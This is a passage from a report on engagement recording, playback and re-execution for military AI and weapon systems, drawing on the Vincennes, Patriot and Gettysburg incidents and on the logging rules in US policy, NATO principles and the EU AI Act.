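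The evidence that the airliner was climbing is very strong. The tapes contain two separate altitude measurements, one from the ship's radar and one transmitted by the airliner, and both rose steadily. Witnesses on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, also remembered it climbing. In recorded radio warnings, the Vincennes crew gave the airliner's altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 at 06:51 and 10,000 at 06:52, so the operators who broadcast the warnings were reading correct, rising figures about two minutes before the captain turned the key.

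About ten hours after the shoot-down, the ship sent a report that the tapes contradict on almost every point:

| | The ship's report | The tapes, just before or at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Course | 185 degrees | 211 degrees |
| Mode II code | 1100 | None |
| Mode III code | 6675 | 6760 |

The figure of 7,800 feet probably came from the falling wreckage. One operator remembered seeing it when the aircraft was 6 miles away, and the investigators matched this to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit. Another operator was sure he had seen 7,800 feet at 10 miles, before the impact, and testified that he hadn't been able to get it out of his mind. The tapes show about 13,000 feet at that distance.

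The recorded button presses showed a confused launch. One operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times, but the requests failed because the officer coordinating the ship's air defence had not completed the authorisation. That officer repeatedly pressed "engage" and got a message to select a weapon. He pressed the correct button three seconds after the captain turned the key.

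The Navy controlled the tapes throughout, so outsiders have to trust its account of how it handled them. A hash deposited with a neutral party would have let them check that account. But the tapes showed that the Navy's own crew was wrong, so it is unlikely that anyone altered them to protect the crew.

### What the tapes could not settle

The tapes contain no Mode II code from the airliner, and its manufacturer, Airbus, had never delivered an aircraft that could send one. Yet several operators remembered seeing code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators concluded that the signal was probably real but came from a different aircraft.

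The operator who reported it was using a separate indicator that picked up replies from a chosen distance. Selecting the airliner on his screen did not change that distance, and he left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The indicator was therefore still set to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew towards the ship. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply. Its signal might not ordinarily have reached the ship, but that morning's weather trapped radio waves near the sea surface and carried them much farther.

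This explanation fits the recorded button actions and the weather. It remains unproven because the system did not link every signal on the indicator to an aircraft it was tracking, and nobody could identify the aircraft that sent the code.

The false reports of a descent were harder to explain. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake". The operator who repeatedly reported the descent had a display that showed the aircraft climbing. Three others supported him, possibly because they had heard his reports.

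Fogarty asked the Navy for medical help, and a psychiatrist and a physiologist flew to Bahrain. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the operator, once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. The investigators also considered the simpler possibility that he read out the distance, which was falling, and others took it for the altitude. The tapes are consistent with both explanations.

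The recorded data also suggest another possible mix-up. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then adopted the number the Sides was using, 4131. A British ship later gave 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. At 06:52, an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 in the ship's report.

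The investigators found that the system never assigned one number to two aircraft at once, so they ruled out a computer error. Someone could still have looked up the old number, though the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

Three gaps in the record made these questions harder to answer:

- *The senior officers' consoles.* Analysts could not recover what the captain, his main air-defence adviser and the officer directing the surface battle did at their consoles. The adviser passed on the reports of a descent, and only his testimony shows whether he checked them.
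- *The internal voice circuit.* The ship recorded more than a dozen radio channels, but the list does not include the internal circuit that carried the reports about the F-14 and its descent. Investigators had to reconstruct who said what, and when, largely from memory.
- *The airliner's flight recorder.* The United States asked Iran for it but did not get it. The investigators thought the pilots were probably not listening to the emergency frequency, but could not confirm this.

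Senior officers also drew different conclusions from the same evidence about the captain's decision. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. These views depend on how much weight the captain gave each piece of information, which a recording cannot show.

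Playback still helped identify possible improvements to the ship. The chairman watched a partial reconstruction at a mock-up of the Aegis control room and noticed that the officers had to look back and forth between displays for essential information. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and Fogarty recommended adding it.

### The Patriot in 1991

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, defended Israel and Saudi Arabia against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), a report by the US congressional auditor GAO, Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders were available, but American commanders did not use them because they feared a recorder could shut the system down. Testing Patriot with a recorder running, as Sundmark and colleagues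 recommend, would have addressed this fear.

Israeli commanders did attach recorders to their Patriot systems, and the data revealed a serious fault. Patriot predicts where a Scud will appear next and ignores radar signals from outside that area. After eight hours of continuous running, the area had shifted by 20%.

The cause was a rounding error. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer used only 24 binary digits when converting that count into seconds. The result fell slightly short, and the shortfall grew the longer the system ran:

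shift = speed of the Scud × 0.000000954 × seconds since start-up

GAO's figures imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. After 20 hours of continuous operation, the Patriot's tracking area had shifted by 137 metres, enough to leave the Scud outside it. After 100 hours, the shift was 687 metres.

The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. It also warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. On 25 February, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base had been running for more than 100 hours and never fired. The corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the system every few hours, which took no more than 90 seconds, would have prevented the error from building up.

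GAO explained this failure without a recording from Dhahran. Its staff checked the Army's explanation against the program code and the machine instructions that caused the error. They needed little data because the fault depended on how long the battery had been running, not on a particular sequence of radar signals.

The number of Scuds that Patriot destroyed was much harder to establish. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, reviewed the evidence for a panel of the American Physical Society. Patriot batteries fired at about 44 Scuds. The Army lowered its estimate of the overall success rate from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May and 59% in April 1992.

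The Army had little evidence. Operators could print some tracking data by pressing a button but did not do so routinely. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer inspected the impact sites for about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later. By then, people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris.

Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used television footage instead, and their results contradicted the Army's. A narrow miss is hard to distinguish from a hit in such footage, because a Scud at 2,000 metres per second and a Patriot at 1,500 approach each other by about 117 metres between frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. Sullivan and colleagues still found most of the technical objections to the video analysis unconvincing and thought the Army should have used the footage. Israel's former defence minister and its wartime chief of staff said that Patriot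 had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of success in only about 9% of engagements, or roughly four Scuds. This was evidence such as Patriot fragments or fragment holes found in a Scud, or radar data showing the Scud slowing sharply amid debris. Another 16% of engagements had weaker support, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close.

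Patriot may still have succeeded in some of the other engagements, since the evidence may have been missing. Full recordings would have narrowed the dispute but might not have ended it. Radar data can show that two missiles met without proving that the Scud's warhead was destroyed, so investigators also needed to inspect the craters promptly.

### Two fatal errors in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

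The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and the US Army shared information from its own investigation. The summary does not mention a recording of the battery's radar data, but it does state that the battery's equipment for querying Mode 4, an encrypted identification code, was working throughout the engagement. The board therefore had some technical information from the American side.

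The board identified several problems:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent.
- Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited view of the surrounding air traffic.
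- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado did not answer the battery's Mode 4 query.

The board could only partly explain the last problem. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the flight, and there was evidence that the navigator had checked its switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The board inferred a fault and considered a loss of power the most likely cause, since some power failures would not have triggered a cockpit warning. It recommended further research into how the transponder could fail.

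US Central Command put more emphasis on the transponder than the British findings did. In American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials blamed the misidentification on the transponder's failure and said the crew had followed existing procedures. This account is compatible with the British findings but leaves out much of what made the error possible. The article cites no recorded data from the battery.

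The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. Two Patriot missiles hit it over Iraq on 2 April. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that Central Command's published summary does not explain why. If both batteries ran the same software, they could have made the same mistake, even though their agreement may have looked like independent confirmation.

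One witness's account suggests that other crews had problems similar to those in the F/A-18 case. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Riggs, who was in a Patriot command post during the war. He described false missile tracks, some of which corresponded to friendly aircraft and others to nothing. He said a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, once ran in shouting at the operators not to shoot.

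The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed both shoot-downs and a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It concluded that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". The board received a briefing on the data available about the friendly-fire incidents, but its full report is classified, so the public cannot tell what the batteries recorded.

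The board could still identify general weaknesses. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and batteries were often cut off from information that other units had. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved about 41,000 coalition flights and only nine engagements with enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare error was likely to occur. The board recommended giving operators more control, a change it could justify without knowing exactly why the software misclassified each aircraft.

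### The Gettysburg in 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, hours after American forces had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. It also fired at a second F/A-18, but nobody died in either incident. The second crew felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

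Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a rapid series of mistakes, made worse by rushed training and failed equipment. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed poor cohesion in the carrier's group of ships and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, where people did not challenge the error strongly enough. A recording might capture the moment when someone should have objected, but investigators need interviews and training records to explain why nobody objected forcefully.

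### Playback, re-execution or neither

Playback settled the basic facts about the Vincennes, and re-execution might have answered some of the questions left open in the other cases.

| Question | Best way to answer it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Was the Iranian airliner climbing, and what did the displays show? | Playback | Settled |
| Where did the military code come from? | Re-execution, with a record of every raw signal | A plausible explanation |
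| Why did operators report a descent? | Neither | Two possible explanations |
| Why did the battery at Dhahran not fire? | Recalculation from the code and the running time | Settled |
| How many Scuds did Patriot destroy? | Playback, together with prompt inspection of the craters | Disputed |
| Would narrower criteria have spared the Tornado? | Re-execution from the battery's radar data | The board thought the criteria contributed |
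| Why did the Tornado's transponder not answer? | Neither, since this required tests of the equipment | A power failure was "most likely" |
| Why did Patriot take the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile? | Re-execution from both batteries' radar data | No public explanation |
| Why did nobody on the Gettysburg stop the error? | Neither | The Navy blamed training and teamwork |

With a recording of the radar signals, engineers could have replayed the signals through Patriot's software and found when the Tornado first met all the classification criteria. They could then have narrowed the criteria to Iraqi missiles, or added a valid transponder reply, and checked whether the classification changed.

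Engineers could also have tested the board's view that waiting would probably have helped. The Tornado kept flying for some seconds after the battery fired, so the recording would have shown whether the software changed its classification before the missile hit. To test a longer delay, they would have had to simulate the rest of the Tornado's descent.

The F/A-18 shoot-down is the clearest case for re-execution. A recording of the display would show only that the software reported a ballistic missile, which the investigators already knew. Engineers could rerun the radar data from each battery to find out whether both batteries made the same error and which measurements led to it, then test a correction on the same data.

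The patrol boat's recorder would need to capture the kinds of data whose absence hampered these investigations. It should save raw identification signals before the software matches them to a contact, and log which contact each operator had selected. It should record the crew's internal conversations as well as the operator's screen, because the person who makes the final decision may rely on a spoken report that contradicts the display.

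## What military and civilian rules require to be recorded

Most rules on military AI require developers to document how they built and tested a system, but very few require a record of what the system did in a particular engagement. Investigators of the fishing-vessel incident would need both. The development file could show how many fishing boats were in the training images, but only a log from the patrol could show the 0.93 score and the frame it was based on.

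### The "traceable" principle and Directive 3000.09

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that it must be "traceable". This principle is mainly about understanding the technology rather than keeping logs. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines it to mean that relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. Its methods, data sources and design documents must also be transparent and auditable. A navy could meet this standard for an autonomous patrol boat with good manuals, staff training and a record of where the training images came from, even if the boat saved nothing from its patrols.

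Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It binds the whole department and covers weapons from design to use. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find, track and prioritise potential targets.

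The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so the navy could argue that it doesn't apply to the patrol boat if the boat has no weapon and only passes targets to another ship. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out potential targets to operators, so the boat's software might count as part of the other ship's weapon system. The navy's interpretation would decide whether the boat had to meet any of the directive's requirements.

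Two of those requirements come close to a duty to record:

- *Auditable design.* A weapon's technologies and data sources must be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by relevant personnel, to a degree that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Scharre (2023) notes that this wording was new. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) used "traceable" for the feedback that operators get on the system's status, which the 2023 version calls "transparent" instead.
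- *Data from weapons in service.* The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. Testers use the data to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features.

Neither rule requires an engagement log. Testers could learn a lot about the boat's safety from the number of false alarms per patrol without keeping the frames that triggered them. The directive sets no retention period and does not mention seeds or reproducible arithmetic. It gives access to "relevant personnel", which leaves out foreign investigators and the fishing crew's families.

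The directive uses one idea from replay, the "operating state", which it defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. It provides for extra tests when a software change creates a new operating state. Developers therefore have to work out the boat's possible states, but nobody has to record the state it was in when it selected the fishing vessel.

The directive also requires officials to verify, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This sensible safeguard could make replay harder. If the navy retrains the network the day after the incident and discards the old weights, nobody can rerun the decision. The directive requires tests of the new version but does not explicitly require anyone to archive the old one.

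Even the Pentagon's general principles for AI are applied unevenly. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The director of the GAO review said the tenets come from a 2021 memo and are not a department instruction. Ten projects are too few to estimate a department-wide rate, and some were at an early stage.

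### The 2026 rewrite and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the "compressed" schedule and asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). With annual reviews of the directive, investigators will have to establish which version was in force on the day of an incident, as they do with the boat's software.

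The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not require engagements to be logged. It defines "AI incident response", including analysis and recovery, but none of its public provisions uses the term. A classified annex may use it.

One provision would help with replay indirectly. It requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The navy should then know when a supplier changed the boat's network, but it would still have to keep a copy of each version.

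The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026, would impose more explicit duties. It would require weapons that use AI in targeting to record target selection data, decision logic and the actions of human operators. The records would also have to identify the commander accountable for the engagement and be detailed enough for a later review of compliance.

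The bill's record-keeping clause sets no retention period or file format. Its wording leaves room for two very different recorders:

| Term in the bill | A record that supports playback | A record that supports re-execution |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection data | Position, label and a score of 0.93 | The exact frames, batch and settings that the network used |
| Decision logic | "Pass on any contact above 0.90" | The software, engine file, starting state and random numbers |
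| Operator actions | "Confirmed at 21:04:10" | The same entry, plus the cycle in which the command took effect |

The first recorder would be enough to check many rules of engagement, for instance whether an authorised person confirmed the target.

The bill would also forbid an uncrewed weapon that has lost its radio link from autonomously selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Targeting decisions made without a link are the most likely to leave no record ashore, so this rule would reduce the need for a recorder that survives capture.

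The Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar record-keeping duty in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that weapons would have to keep records of target selection data and logic. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could reveal a weakness across the whole fleet if crews recognise and report the incidents.

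The testing office would have to check that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version has less detail and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang calls the Senate text's path through Congress uncertain.

The House version could still affect the patrol boat. It would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive might then cover software that draws up a list of targets but never controls a weapon.

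The previous year's defence act, which is already law, requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Such an assessment documents a model in general, so investigators would still need a log to examine an individual decision.

### The Political Declaration, NATO and the United Kingdom

More than 50 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It is not legally binding. The provision closest to a record-keeping rule is that states should develop military AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. The provision repeats much of the American "traceable" principle, including its focus on development.

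In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under one of them, explainability and traceability, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for review and validation by NATO or its members. The principles don't list what data to record or set a retention period, so two allies could both follow them on a joint patrol and still produce logs that can't be compared.

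The United Kingdom's JSP 936 (2024) has more force inside its own government because it is a directive for the Ministry of Defence. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI and requires teams to assess and document ethical risks. It builds on an earlier British principle that relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that the means to do so must be designed into the system. Such means include recorders, clear displays and training courses.

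A documented risk assessment can still help investigators a great deal, because it can record what the developers knew, which replaying the system's decisions cannot establish. If the patrol boat's file shows that its developers knew glare made the network confuse fishing vessels with armed boats, responsibility may shift from the operator to the people who approved the boat for service.

### The UN weapons talks

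Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019, they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. Investigators need records to apply either principle to a disputed attack, but none of the 11 principles requires states to keep them.

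On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision therefore does not yet require anyone to keep an engagement log.

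### The case for mandatory engagement logs

International law already obliges states to investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed. Some of those investigations will be impossible if a state fields a weapon without a recorder. Voluntary recording is least reliable when it matters most. In 1991, for example, American commanders left Patriot's recorders unused. If a state has to log every engagement, including the uneventful ones, it can't leave out embarrassing patrols unnoticed.

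States have three main objections to such a duty.

Secrecy is the most serious objection to keeping a log, because a captured log can help an enemy and even a list of engagements can reveal where a navy operates. But this is a better reason to encrypt the log and limit who can read it than to keep no log.

Recording requirements can add expense, weight and delay. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", NPR reports. Requiring a cheap drone to keep every raw frame would be a burden, but the burden would be far smaller if it had to keep only settings, scores, commands and a short window of frames. Engineers need much of the same data to find out why a weapon missed.

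The objection to *intrusive inspection* applies to showing logs to foreigners. A government can order its own navy to keep logs without admitting foreign inspectors. An international agreement could start with that requirement, then add deposited hashes like those in the glass-box proposal, and reserve disclosure of full records for suspicious cases. Treating these three steps as one demand makes it easier for states to reject the logging requirement, which is the least burdensome.

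If only the navy could read the log, the fishing crew's families would still have to take the navy's word for what happened. But a later court, parliament or government could examine the recorded frames, as long as the boat had not overwritten them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a more explicit duty to log use than the military rules above. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, policing and border control. Three articles divide up the work:

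| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, which develop the system or sell it under their own name | Build a system that can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, which use the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so it can be longer, and other laws can change it. Authorities can demand the logs from a provider by submitting a reasoned request. People affected by some high-risk decisions have a right to an explanation, but the Act does not give them a general right to the logs.

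Article 12 lets the developer decide most of what the log contains. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the product after its sale, and monitoring its use. UN vehicle regulations instead list the specific readings a car must save and how often it must save them.

The Act specifies the minimum contents of the log for one kind of system, which identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If a similar rule applied to the patrol boat, the recorder would keep the image of the fishing vessel and the name of the operator who confirmed the match. But the rule would allow it to discard the image of an armed boat that the network missed, as a recorder triggered only by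 high scores would.

The six-month minimum applies to the logs that the system generates, so its cost depends on what the developer chose to log. Suppose the boat made 180 eight-hour patrols in six months:

| What the boat logs | Storage for six months |
|---|---|
| Positions, labels and scores of 20 contacts | 42 gigabytes |
| Five 90-second windows of raw frames per patrol | 20 terabytes |
| H.264 video of every patrol | 78 terabytes |
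| All raw frames that the network reads | 1,290 terabytes |

A developer who logs only the first row has a strong commercial advantage over one who logs the last.

Six months can also be too short. In the Tesla case, about five years passed between the crash and the recovery of the data from the car's computer. Other laws may require a company that expects a lawsuit to keep its records longer, but this helps only if someone complains before the ordinary period runs out.

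The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation much longer, available to authorities for ten years after the product goes on the market. This documentation covers the system's design, software version, training data and tests. Eight years after an incident, investigators might therefore find a full description of the network but no record of what it did during the incident.

Another article requires the provider, after a serious incident, to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule is valuable for replay because a routine update can destroy the original software, but it does not require the provider to prove that the preserved system can repeat the decision.

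The Act does not apply to a purely military boat, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates them. If a coastguard used the same software to detect people crossing a border in small boats, the Act could apply.

These duties have not started even for civilian systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and border control, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

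### Voluntary standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a project on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. It covers common logging capabilities and a model for the information in a log. The AI Act is worded too generally to guarantee that investigators can read records from several manufacturers, and a shared model would help them do so.

The engineering association IEEE's standard 7001 (2021) sets out how to specify and measure the transparency of an autonomous system. It defines separate levels, from 0 to 5, for groups including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A system that displays clear explanations on screen can therefore score well for users but badly for investigators.

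Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A navy could write them into its order for the patrol boat, but it should still list the seeds, checkpoints and engine files it wants, because a manufacturer can build a well-organised log that lacks them.

### What an engineer could leave out

The smallest log that a reviewer might accept for the fishing vessel could contain two entries. The first would give the time, position, software version, label and score, and the second would give the operator's identity and the time of the confirmation. Together they would take up perhaps 100 bytes. They would support a useful playback and let a reviewer check who approved the target.

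Directive 3000.09, the Political Declaration, NATO's principles and the AI Act's logging articles do not require systems to record seeds or generator state, or to use arithmetic that gives the same result twice, so records kept only to comply with them would not support re-execution.

| What re-execution needs | Closest requirement | What the engineer could omit |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | None in those four texts | Seeds, draws and generator state |
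| Software and weights | AI Act documentation of the software version | An archived copy that still runs |
| Camera frames | "Target selection data" in Schiff's bill, and matched inputs under the AI Act's biometric rule | Frames in which the software found nothing |
| Starting state | Tests of operating states under Directive 3000.09 | Checkpoints from the patrol |
| Order of events | Events relevant to risk under the AI Act | The order of messages and the contents of each batch |
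| Repeatable arithmetic | None in those four texts | The engine file, GPU model and library versions |

An authority could argue that some of these omissions breach the AI Act's general duty to provide "appropriate" traceability, for example if the boat chose its route at random and nobody could later explain the choice. The engineer could reply that the logged route was enough to monitor the boat. Without a more specific standard, the authority would have to establish the breach after the seed had been lost.

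A navy could require a demonstration rather than a longer list of compulsory fields, which would help but would go out of date as designs changed. Before accepting the first boat, its inspectors would choose a moment from a recorded test patrol and give the manufacturer only the log and the archived software. The manufacturer would have to reproduce every action on a second computer, with the scores within an agreed tolerance. The test would probably reveal a missing seed, checkpoint or engine file while engineers could still fix the recorder.
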